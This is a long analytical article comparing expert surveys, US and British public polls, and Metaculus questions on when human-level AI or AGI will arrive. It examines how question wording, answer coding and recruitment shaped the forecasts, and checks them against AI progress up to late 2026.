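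The evidence since 2023 is clearer for tasks that AI Impacts added to its survey that year. Grace and colleagues found that respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. That forecast looks somewhat too late, because by late 2026 AI models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Respondents were much further off on famous unsolved problems in mathematics. They expected AI to solve one in 27 years, about 20 years after writing a best-selling novel, but it did so in three.

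### Forecasting what AI had already done

AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022. Only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents had also taken part in 2016, so the two sets of forecasts come mostly from different people.

The 2022 forecasts did much worse. By mid-2023, Alexander counted nine tasks that AI had done before the median date forecast in 2022, and none that it had done on time or late. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being done so soon. If the respondents had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 tasks would ever have been done that early.

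Some of the nine had already happened when the survey went out. Pluribus had won at poker in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 didn't expect AI to play that well until 2027. AI could write simple Python code and sort unfamiliar images into groups by 2021, but respondents predicted 2025 for both.

Alexander considered whether these were unfair trick questions, since researchers who saw a finished task on the list might have assumed that they had misunderstood it. To check this, Alexander looked at five tasks that AI first managed with ChatGPT, about three months after the survey closed. AI had not yet done these tasks when the researchers answered, but respondents still expected them to take between four and ten years. This is good evidence against the trick-question explanation, although one system did all five tasks, so they are closer to one big surprise than to five independent ones.

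The researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would do the tasks. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the actual order. They had rated Angry Birds the easiest task in both surveys.

Alexander's explanation starts from Platt's law, an old joke that human-level AI is always thirty years away. Whatever the year, respondents may choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard but solvable problem. Every forecast date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022 if they did only that, and none would have moved if they had stuck to their earlier forecasts. The median shift was three years. The raw medians fit this explanation fairly well, as half of those from 2022 are exactly five years away. But the most common wait in 2016 was ten years, so respondents had noticed some of the progress.

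Grace and colleagues found that forecast dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11 between 2022 and 2023. Even so, the tasks with the earliest dates on the 2023 list were writing simple Python code and writing history essays, both of which Alexander had already marked as done.

### Why people can dispute the scores

Alexander calls the dating of these achievements "hard and subjective", and the article's two tables disagree on two of them. In the first table, AI learned to film a scene from a new angle in 2021 and to transcribe accented speech as well as a person in 2022. The second marks both as still undone. The median forecast in 2016 was 2026 for both tasks, so if the second table is right, AI did only four tasks sooner than the researchers expected instead of six, and the verdict would lean towards overoptimism.

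A second difficulty is judging whether a task is "feasible". In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if a top lab with ample resources could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not any lab wanted to. Scorers have to look for demonstrations, which come later than feasibility and sometimes never come, so forecasts look more overoptimistic than they were. Angry Birds may be an example, because the lack of winning entries in its AI competition doesn't show that a leading lab would need more than a year to build one.

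Counting a task as done only once AI is deployed would further delay the recorded date. The 2016 median forecast for telephone banking was 2022, and Alexander still counted the task as undone in 2023. The question requires AI to handle unusual requests as well as human staff do, without annoying customers more. A bank might hold back a system that met this standard because of regulation or the cost of rare mistakes.

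Short labels can also change what a task requires. Alexander's list describes the laundry task as folding "as well as the best humans". In the survey, the AI had to fold as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee, which requires less skill but rules out a slow robot. The novel only had to be "good enough" to reach the *New York Times* best-seller list, so it could qualify without selling any copies if judges could agree on its quality.

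### Cognitive tasks and physical tasks

When researchers were wrong about cognitive tasks, they mostly expected AI to succeed later than it did. All six tasks on which Alexander found the 2016 forecasts too late involve language, code or images. The 2022 forecasts were too late for every task that had been settled by mid-2023, and the 2023 forecast for unsolved mathematics was too late by more than twenty years.

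Games are the main exception. StarCraft, Angry Birds and one of the Atari tasks were all overdue in 2023, although none of them requires a body. This is plausibly because the leading labs had moved on from games to language models. If so, the forecasts were wrong partly because researchers could not foresee what the labs would work on.

There is much less evidence on physical tasks, too little to establish a pattern. Only three of the original 32 tasks need a robot: folding laundry, running the race and assembling a LEGO set. Laundry was the only one forecast to be achieved by 2023, and that forecast was too early.

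Researchers became more cautious in their forecasts for physical work. Between 2016 and 2022 the median moved 5.5 years later for laundry and six years later for the race, about twice the typical shift, though it moved only one year for LEGO. Forecasts for occupations were similarly split. Grace and colleagues report that the forecasts for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons were later in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, while the forecast for AI researchers moved earlier. These changes reflect researchers' beliefs about robots, which may be as mistaken as their earlier views on essays.

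The difference matters for forecasts of HLMI because machines must be able to do every task to qualify, so the date depends on the slowest tasks. Large errors on code and mathematics are a reason to expect HLMI before 2047, but a weaker one if physical tasks take the longest. The 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to wire a new house in about 2040, only seven years before their date for HLMI.

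## The first direct comparisons of public and expert forecasts, 2017 and 2018

In June 2018 the polling company YouGov asked 2,000 US adults how likely machines were to outperform people at almost all useful work within 10, 20 and 50 years. Their average forecast gave a 50% chance by 2026, 35 years earlier than the 2061 forecast of AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2016. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney, had put the same question to experts and laypeople in early 2017 and found a gap of 22 to 26 years between their forecasts.

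### The US public in 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published the YouGov results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a report from the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and kept 2,000, matched to the US population on gender, age, race and education, according to the center's *Appendix A*.

Respondents first read that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist when machines could do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". These tasks included asking subtle common-sense questions, as a travel agent does, but not tasks that law or custom reserves for people. Respondents then used a slider to give the chance that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. The answers fell into seven bands, each represented by a single value, so anything from 40% to 60% counted as 50% (Center for the Governance of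 AI, *Appendix B*).

| HLMI exists by | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean | Median, computer science or engineering degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 54% | 70% | 54% | 50% |
| 2038 | 50% | 70% | 88% | 70% | 70% |
| 2068 | 70% | 88% | 97% | 80% | 73% |

The median of 54% for 2028 is an artefact, since none of the seven bands has that value. About 13% of respondents answered "I don't know" to the ten-year question, and the analysts assigned them the average of everyone else's answers, which was 54%. The median respondent was one of them. Among people who gave a forecast, the median answer was in the 40–60% band.

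To compare the public with researchers, Zhang and Dafoe combined the public's answers using Grace and colleagues' 2016 method. The survey's chapter on forecasts, the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, reports the result as a 50% chance by 2026. That is slightly before the ten-year mark, when the mean answer was already above 50%.

People with a degree in computer science or engineering were a little more cautious, mainly about the long run. Their mean forecast for 2068 was 69%, against 81% for everyone else. There were only 195 of them, but their answers were much closer to the rest of the public's than to the researchers', so a general technical education does not seem to close the gap. Zhang said in an interview for the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that people with these degrees were also keener on developing AI, which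 suggests that in this group greater enthusiasm did not mean earlier forecasts.

### Whether the 35-year gap is real

The two years between the surveys matter little. The gap is slightly larger when counted in years from each survey instead of by calendar date, because the public expected HLMI in 8 years and the researchers in 45. Researchers' opinions also seem to have been stable at the time. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed AI researchers again in late 2019 and found a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. The same method gives 2058 for the 2016 answers. It takes the median of the curves' parameters instead of averaging the curves.

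The difference in definitions is a more serious problem. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The public was asked about machines that could do almost all tasks better than the median person, regardless of cost. Taken literally, the median-person standard is very low for skilled work. The median adult cannot remove an appendix or translate from Korean, so a machine that did either passably would already be better.

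Zhang and Dafoe doubted that the definitions explained much of the gap, because they thought it was too large and because they had found similar results in a July 2017 pilot survey, which they say used the researchers' definition. In the pilot, Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, gave median chances of 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. But the pilot wording they quote is about computers with "the intelligence of an average human being". That is no stricter than the 2018 definition and arguably looser, so the pilot does not show what the public would have said about machines that beat human workers at everything.

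The 2019 survey of researchers is a better test because its wording is much closer to the public's version than the 2016 wording was. Zhang and colleagues asked 289 researchers when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is still harder than the public's version, because a machine would have to translate better than the median paid translator, rather than the median person. Even so, the researchers' date was 2060, 34 years after the public's.

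The same survey suggests that definitions may account for part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues also asked people who had taken part in 2016 to forecast again using the original, stricter definition. The 49 whose answers they could match gave 2076, 16 years later than the new respondents' forecast under the easier definition. In 2016 these 49 had given 2062, close to the date for the whole sample, so they had not been unusually cautious. If the wording caused the whole 16-year difference, it would explain a little under half of the gap between the public and the researchers of 2016. With so few people, the shift from 2062 to 2076 was not statistically significant, and the real effect could be much smaller.

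The question format probably made the gap look smaller than it was. Everyone in the public survey gave probabilities for fixed years, and researchers give later dates when asked this way. The researchers' date of 2061 combines answers from both question formats, so using only the researchers who were asked about fixed years would have given a later date and a wider gap.

Guessing is harder to rule out. Someone with no opinion can choose "equally likely as unlikely" for ten years and then move the slider up for twenty and fifty, which produces roughly the medians in the table. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* lists the average likelihoods that respondents gave elsewhere in the survey to 15 global risks, from food crises to terrorist attacks, and to 13 problems that AI might cause in the United States. All 28 averages are between 45% and 69%. The 54% for HLMI within ten years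 is in the same range, so it may reflect how people use a percentage scale as much as what they believe about AI.

Respondents paid at least some attention to the question, since the share who thought HLMI "very likely" rose from 7% at ten years to 18% at twenty and 41% at fifty. But the 2026 date depends almost entirely on the ten-year answers, which respondents with no real opinion would push towards 50% by choosing the middle band. If the shortest period had been 20 years, some of the people who chose the middle band for ten years might have chosen it for twenty, which would have made the public's date later.

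### Walsh's experts and readers

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, avoided the problems of wording and timing by giving everyone the same questionnaire between 20 January and 5 February 2017. The 200 AI experts were authors from two leading AI conferences. The 101 robotics experts were either authors from a leading robotics conference or Fellows of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, who belonged to its robotics society.

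The 548 non-experts were readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. They had clicked on a link in an article about an AI program that had just beaten some of the world's top poker players. The article also discussed a study by Frey and Osborne of which jobs machines could take over, and ended by inviting readers to contribute to the "wisdom of the crowd". These readers were far from typical of the public. Of The Conversation's readers, 85% had a degree, 40% earned $100,000 or more a year, and about two thirds lived in Australia or the United States.

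Respondents first classified 70 occupations as either at risk of automation within two decades or not. The list came from Frey and Osborne, who had worked with a small group of economists and machine-learning researchers to label 37 of the 70 as at risk. Respondents then chose the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI existed, by which Walsh meant a computer able to match or beat a typical person in most professions.

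| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Occupations at risk, out of 70 (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 | 29.0 |
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 | 31.1 |
| Readers of The Conversation | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 | 36.5 |

The years are medians, which Walsh estimated by interpolating between the options on the form. The last dated option was 2100, so the experts' 90% dates mainly indicate that they expected a long wait.

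All three groups answered identical questions, so neither the definition nor the date of the survey can explain why the readers expected HLMI so much sooner. A habit of answering "fifty-fifty" cannot explain it either, because respondents were choosing years, not probabilities. The weak point is the recruitment, because people who finish an article about a machine beating poker champions and then volunteer for a survey on automation are likely to be more impressed by AI than most. They had also just read about the work the questions came from, which may be why their median count of occupations at risk was 37, exactly the number that Frey and Osborne had labelled.

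The groups disagreed less about jobs than about HLMI, where their forecasts were 22 years apart. The readers marked about a sixth more occupations than the AI experts did, and the difference was highly statistically significant. People who put HLMI later also tended to mark fewer occupations. Walsh concluded that society might have more time to adapt than the public feared, and that researchers should dampen the public's expectations.

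The gap between public and expert forecasts also depends on which experts are asked. Walsh's readers gave a 50% date of 2039, and the experts in Müller and Bostrom's earlier poll gave 2040, so comparing those two groups would have shown almost no gap at the 50% mark. Walsh points out that 72 of the 170 people in that poll were attending a conference on AGI, where researchers are predisposed to expect it early, and that only 29 came from a list of the most cited people in AI.

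Walsh's AI experts and the researchers surveyed in 2016 both gave 2061, although Walsh asked about "most professions", which is much easier to achieve than the 2016 survey's "every task". Researchers surveyed in 2019 gave 2060. The similarity of these dates makes it doubtful that researchers adjusted their forecasts much to the exact wording. They may have been reporting a general sense that human-level AI was about four decades away.

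### The dates against AI in late 2026

The date from the US public's average forecast has arrived. Machines have probably met the public's definition of HLMI for most of what people do at a computer, so whether HLMI has arrived depends on whether they also meet it for physical work. In November, Mollick (2026) judged in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Anthropic's new model was "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. The public's definition requires only that machines be better than the median person, who is not an expert at most of these tasks.

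AI models score lower on tests of paid work, but these tests use a professional standard. For *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave AI models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing charts and planning research projects. The best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if an employee had submitted it. Newer models, including the one that Mollick reviewed, also fell short of the employee standard in Hong's follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects to a standard a client would pay for. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

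These results are more relevant to Walsh's definition, which is about whole professions. The readers' forecast looks reasonable so far on that definition. They gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2039, and AI cannot yet carry out most professions. The experts' dates for a 50% chance, 2061 and 2065, are still more than thirty years away, and only an early arrival could show that they were too late. Walsh's experts gave only a 10% chance by 2033 to 2035, so an arrival in the next seven or eight years would be strong evidence against their forecasts.

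For the US public's ten-year forecast to come true by June 2028, machines would have to become better than the median person at most physical work. Taken literally, this definition is hardest to meet for simple chores, because nearly everyone can make a bed or clean a kitchen. The robotics company Figure reported in September 2026 that its humanoid robots had completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes (Salvador, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 2026). The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole task. Experts who spoke to CBS News for *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) thought that wider adoption would take years. The definition doesn't require adoption, but a robot that fails at nearly half of such chores is not yet better than the median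 person at them.

Eighteen months is a short time to close that gap across cleaning, building, caring and repair work, so the ten-year forecast will probably be wrong. It will not be wrong by much, because the public's average forecast was only 54%. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.29 if HLMI does not exist in 2028 and 0.21 if it does, both close to the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get.

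## Polls of the public since 2021

The 2018 survey gave Americans a written definition of human-level AI and asked for probabilities. Most pollsters since have asked simpler questions. Some ask people to guess a number of years or choose a decade, and others ask only whether machines will ever overtake people. The answers are hard to reconcile. In mid-2023 the median American guess was that AGI was two years away, but in October 2025, 61% of Americans told YouGov that AI would probably never surpass human intelligence.

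### The AIMS survey

The AIMS survey is run by Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people regard AI systems and whether they think such systems deserve moral concern. The institute surveyed 1,232 US adults in late 2021, 1,169 in spring 2023 and 1,099 in late 2024. In these main waves, it asked when AI will be sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences, which is a different question from when AI will match human abilities.

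The dates for AGI come from a one-time supplementary survey of 1,099 adults between May and July 2023 (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). The institute recruited people through commercial online panels and weighted the answers to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. Respondents' median guesses were two years until the first AGI, five until the first human-level AI and five until the first superintelligence.

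Pauketat and colleagues defined several other terms for their respondents, including "large language models" and "sentience", but deliberately left these three undefined to learn how people responded to the words themselves. Sentience Institute later defended the choice, saying that experts don't agree on definitions either and that the answers would give a baseline for later surveys.

The order of the medians suggests that respondents were not using the terms as specialists do. Forecasters mostly treat AGI and human-level AI as the same thing and superintelligence as well beyond both. The public put AGI three years before human-level AI, and superintelligence at the same time as human-level AI. Sentience Institute takes this to mean that people expect AI to become general first and then quickly reach human and superhuman ability. Another possible explanation is that five is a round number,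 and someone with only a vague idea of how human-level AI differs from superintelligence could easily have typed it for both.

BroBible, relaying a *New Scientist* article on the survey, reported that 30% of respondents believed AGI already existed. On the main survey's question about sentient AI, the institute counted "already" as zero years. If it did the same for AGI, the two-year median is a poor guide to when the other respondents expected AGI to arrive.

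Suppose that out of 100 respondents, 30 say AGI already exists, 10 say it never will, and 60 guess a future date. The institute left out people who answered "never", which leaves 90 answers here, 30 of them counted as zero years. The median is then about the 45th answer, which is the 15th earliest of the 60 future dates. So only about a quarter of the people who expected AGI in the future would have guessed two years or less, and their own median would have been later.

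### The AGI date that passed in 2025

The median guess was two years, or mid-2025. That was wrong if AGI means a machine that can do most human jobs, since the best score on the Remote Labor Index, the test of freelance work, was only 2.5% in October 2025. If AGI means a program that can hold a sensible conversation about almost anything, it arguably existed before the survey began, and the 30% who said so were right.

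The respondents expected AGI to come before human-level AI, which suggests that they understood "AGI" loosely. It would be unfair to mark them wrong for failing to predict something they may have called by a different name. Sentience Institute pointed out in December 2023 that the respondents' two-year forecast was close to Metaculus forecasters' date for a weaker kind of AGI, which was then 2026.

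Even with an agreed definition of AGI, its failure to arrive by the median date would be weak evidence that the public forecasts badly. Respondents each gave a single guess without a probability, so someone who typed "2" might have been nearly certain or thought it only slightly more likely than "3". Half of the answers that counted were also at or above the median. The passing of the date does show that the figure was a poor basis for planning, since a government that read "AGI in two years" in 2023 could not have known what to prepare for.

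The median forecasts for both human-level AI and superintelligence fall in mid-2028. It should be easier to tell whether superintelligence has arrived, because most people would expect it to beat humans at nearly everything. People may still disagree, since AI has already solved mathematical problems that no one else had solved but can't reliably tidy a living room.

### Polls with other wording

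The British research firm Public First asked Americans when they thought someone would first develop an AI "as smart as a human", telling them that either a program or a robot would count. Respondents chose from a list of periods. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports that 55% expected this by the end of the 2030s, including 28% who thought it had already happened. In the previous year's poll of 2,052 adults, 56% had expected it by then.

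"As smart as a human" is easier to understand than "AGI", but people still disagree about what it requires. The earlier poll, reported in *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023), asked what an AI would have to do to be that smart. The most common answer, from 47%, was to hold a conversation with a human, which chatbots could already do, while 40% said it would have to discover a new scientific idea. In 2024, over 40% thought it would have to feel emotions, so for them better reasoning or coding would not be enough.

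In Public First's 2024 UK poll, 47% of respondents expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, eight percentage points fewer than in the United States. In response to another 2024 question, 39% of British adults expected AI ten times as intelligent as a human by the end of the 2040s, compared with around half in the US poll.

The most detailed definitions are in a survey that the polling firm Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. The firm questioned 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Before answering, they read that expert-level AI would "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks", such as treating patients, running a company's strategy for several years and doing original research without guidance. They also read that superhuman AI would far exceed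 the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), very few respondents thought that expert-level or superhuman AI would never exist. They expected superhuman AI to take much longer than expert-level AI, whereas the AIMS respondents had given human-level AI and superintelligence the same median forecast. A likely reason is that the poll's definitions spelled out how far apart the two stages were. Respondents were also told, in the description of superhuman AI, that many researchers expect a rapid transition between the stages, perhaps within weeks, which should have brought the two forecasts closer together, but few believed it.

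The description of expert-level AI may have discouraged people from answering "already exists". Respondents were told that Google, OpenAI and other companies were "actively working to develop" it, which implies that nobody had yet succeeded. Neither AIMS nor Public First's question included such a hint.

YouGov has a longer-running question, but doesn't ask respondents for a date. Twice a year since January 2021, it has asked between 1,001 and 1,085 US adults which of several statements they agree with most. The statements, listed in Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026), are that most robots are already more intelligent than humans, that robots will be able to become so in the future, and that they never will. Respondents can also choose "none of these" or "don't know". Because the first statement is about most robots, someone who thinks that the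 best chatbots are already more intelligent than people, but that most robots aren't yet, would have to choose the second.

In the British version of this question, 50% thought robots would surpass people in the future, 19% thought they never would, and 18% didn't know, according to TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023).

In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens about the present instead. A third of them (33%) said AI could think better than the average person, 25% said about the same and 29% said worse. The answers changed a good deal with the type of thinking:

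| AI compared with people | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Questions that need complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Questions that need creativity | 25% | 37% |

Answers changed surprisingly little when the person AI was compared with changed. When YouGov replaced the average person with the average college professor, the share who thought AI was better fell only from 33% to 30%, and the share who thought it was worse stayed at 29%. Americans may not rate professors' thinking highly, but it seems more likely that many respondents were giving a general opinion of AI and paying little attention to the comparison. This suggests that a pollster who changes "average human" to "human expert" may not get much later dates unless the wording makes the difference vivid, as Bryson Gillette's did.

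Politics also affected the answers. In the poll, 52% of respondents said AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump, and 51% said the same of Joe Biden. Democrats and Republicans each rated the other side's politicians lower, so answers about named people evidently reflect opinions of those people as well as beliefs about AI.

### Counting "already", "never" and "don't know"

Public First's 2024 poll found that 55% of Americans believed AI would reach human level by the end of the 2030s. This almost certainly includes the 28% who thought it had already done so, because otherwise 83% would have chosen the 2030s or earlier, leaving only 17% for later dates, "never" and "don't know".

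Taking away the 28% leaves 27% who expected human-level AI to arrive between the poll and the end of 2039. How large that group looks depends on who else is counted. In the 2023 poll, 12% said, in answer to a separate question, that AI could never be as smart as a human. If the same share held that view in 2024, the results are:

| Who is counted | Calculation | Human-level AI by the end of 2039 |
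|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 55 / 100 | 55% |
| Everyone except those who say "never" | 55 / 88 | 63% |
| Everyone except those who say "already" | 27 / 72 | 38% |
| Only people who neither say "already" nor "never" | 27 / 60 | 45% |

The median date also changes, from no later than the 2030s among all adults to after 2039 among people who don't think human-level AI exists yet. AIMS used something like the second row, which gives the earliest dates of the four rows.

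All of these totals include people with no opinion. If they made up 10% of the sample, removing them from the last row would turn 27 out of 60 into 27 out of 50, or 54%. YouGov found that 50% of British adults expected robots to surpass people, which is 61% of those who had a view. Both ways of counting are valid, but a reader who sees only "most people expect" can't tell whether it means most of the public or most of those who gave a view.

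In the July 2026 poll, 58% of Americans said AI thought at least as well as the average person, and 54% said it thought no better. Both figures include the 25% who answered "about the same", so the poll could support two opposite headlines.

How a pollster offers "never" as an answer matters even more, apparently because some people don't think of it until they see a reason for it. When Bryson Gillette put "never" at the end of a list of dates, very few people chose it. Bryson Gillette also asked the same respondents how advanced AI would be developed, and included options in which something prevented it. On that question, 15% expected expert-level AI to be prevented and 23% expected the same for superhuman AI.

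The 61% in October 2025 came from a YouGov poll for Yahoo that used yet another format, asking 1,770 US adults how likely they thought various statements were. Android Central reported that 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". In the same poll, 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. At least 24% must therefore have called both statements likely, although the two are hard to reconcile. People tend to agree with plausible statements shown one at a time. The 19% in the British tracker is a better guide to how many people firmly believe "never", because its respondents had to choose between that and other answers.

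The share who answer "already" also depends on who is in the sample. In late 2024 Sentience Institute gave its main survey to its usual panel and to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits volunteers for academic studies. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) found that 17% of the usual panel believed sentient AI existed, compared with 11% of the Prolific group. More of the Prolific group had talked with a robot or AI (64%, compared with 29% of the panel). Familiarity with AI might therefore make people less likely to say that sentient AI already exists, although the groups also differed in education, politics and religion. Familiarity seems to have the opposite effect on answers about reasoning, since Americans who used AI a lot were more likely than others to say in YouGov's 2026 poll that it reasoned better than people.

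### Whether the dates moved after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the first two AIMS waves. The median guess for how long sentient AI would take to arrive fell from ten years in 2021 to five in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) classed the drop as not statistically significant after correcting for the large number of comparisons, but a shorter summary by Sentience Institute counted it as significant.

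A change in the survey form might explain part of the fall. In 2021, respondents typed 0 if they thought AI would never be sentient and −1 if they thought it already was. In 2023 the institute swapped the two codes. Anyone who skipped the instructions and typed 0 to mean "zero years from now" would have been left out of the 2021 median as a "never" but counted as the earliest possible answer in 2023. Nobody knows how many people did this. The fall might be real, but because the codes changed and the question was about sentience, it is weak evidence that ChatGPT led the public to expect human-level AI sooner.

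Americans in the 2018 survey already expected human-level AI by 2026, so there is some reason to doubt that the public came to expect it soon because of a chatbot.

Public First's polls began only after ChatGPT's release, and their results barely changed over the following year, even though GPT-4 came out in that time. The share of Americans who expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s went from 56% to 55%, and the British share from 49% to 47%. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024) described the British figures as level, and changes this small could easily come from sampling. In 2024, 51% of Americans said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, but the share expecting human-level AI by the end of the 2030s had not risen.

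Although the total held steady, opinion may have shifted from expecting human-level AI soon to thinking it already exists. Dupont and colleagues give two figures for the share who thought in 2023 that it already existed, 28% in their summary and 21% in the main text. If 21% is correct, that share grew by seven points in a year, while the share expecting human-level AI later, but before 2040, fell from 35% to 27%. If 28% is correct, hardly anything changed.

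There is less evidence for 2025 and 2026. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that comparable long-run polling on AI is rare, and YouGov's tracker, one of the few exceptions, has no question about expected dates, so it can't show whether they have changed. Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026) reports that Sentience Institute ran another AIMS wave and another supplement in 2025, but gives no new dates. In February 2026 the institute still said the public expected AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence within two to five years, which are the medians from 2023.

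The share of Americans who think human-level AI already exists seems to have grown. In Public First's 2024 poll, 28% said that an AI as smart as a human existed. By July 2026, 58% told YouGov that AI could think at least as well as the average person. Part of the difference must come from the questions. Public First's respondents had to pick "already" from a list of dates, while YouGov offered three comparisons, two of which counted towards the 58%. "The average person" is also a lower standard than "a human" for respondents who imagine a clever human. But the gap is 30 percentage points, and AI improved greatly between the two polls, so wording probably doesn't explain all of it.

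This makes the old questions harder to use. As more people decide that human-level AI has arrived, those who still name a future date are increasingly the sceptics, so their median can move later even if nobody has become more sceptical. The AIMS method instead counts "already" as zero years, so its median is zero once more than half of the people it counts give that answer, whatever the others expect.

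## The Metaculus questions on the first general AI system

Metaculus has run two questions about AGI since 2020, one on the first "weakly general" AI system and the other on the first general one. Both use a list of tests instead of the vague terms found in most polls. At the latest reading, in July 2026, neither question had resolved, and the median dates were September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI.

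### What a system has to do

The weaker Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), opened on 18 January 2020. The stronger one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), opened on 23 August that year. Each requires a single AI system to pass four tests.

| Question | Test | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, for conversation in text | Probably met |
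| Weaker | Solve Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to | Probably met |
| Weaker | Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Score met, training condition doubtful |
| Weaker | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, in under 100 hours of play | Still open in February, apparently untested since |
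| Stronger | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to unmask the machine | Apparently untested |
| Stronger | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions written for people | Apparently untested, probably too hard for current robots |
| Stronger | Average at least 90% on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each | Average roughly met, single subjects unclear |
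| Stronger | Solve at least 90% of programming problems from the APPS benchmark at the first attempt | No recent score |

In February 2026 Mollick counted three of the weaker question's four tests as passed, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game. These are three different models, but newer ones can presumably do everything the older ones did. The limit on training data is a bigger obstacle, because a company that trains its models on much of the web will struggle to show that they were trained on fewer than ten SAT exams.

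Indirect evidence suggests that a current model could learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reviews the results of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, including those on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. However, *Montezuma's Revenge* tests timing as well as exploration, so success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't guarantee success in the game.

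The stronger question requires a much harder Turing test than the ones AI has passed. A study cited in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) found that language models pass a standard three-party test, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) gave the same models a simple and an enhanced version, and concluded from the differences that the test should be refined instead of abandoned. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded Metaculus, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that a highly adversarial version can probe almost any human ability, for example by having experts question the machine about their own field. A two-hour test with such judges would be demanding. For Astra, AGI Society lists only Turing test results from earlier GPT models.

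One successful demonstration would be enough to pass the robotics test. But Figure's humanoid robots still failed at nearly half of simple household chores in September 2026, and the test's model car has far smaller parts than a bed.

The programming test has a different problem because its benchmark, APPS, is no longer widely used. GPT-4 solved 22% of the APPS problems, and most of the best models since then have no published score. Metaculus has a separate group of questions about the benchmark's introductory problems. One of them resolved at 54.5%. The group was due to finish resolving in December 2025, but Metaculus still listed it as awaiting resolution in June 2026.

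Metaculus administrators can replace an obsolete source with an equivalent one, unless the question rules that out. They are reluctant to change the meaning of an open question because that is unfair to people who have already forecast on it. If the wording proves unworkable, they can annul the question, and nobody gets a score. Anyone forecasting the date of "general AI" here is therefore also guessing how the administrators will treat tests from 2020.

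### How Metaculus combines the forecasts

On a date question, each forecaster draws a probability curve, built from up to five overlapping distributions. Metaculus keeps only the latest curve from each person and numbers them from the oldest (*n* = 1) to the newest. Each curve gets a weight of *e*^√*n*, and the community's chance of arrival by time *t* is the weighted average

*F*(*t*) = Σ *e*^√*n* *F*ₙ(*t*) / Σ *e*^√*n*

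where *F*ₙ(*t*) is the chance given by person *n*.
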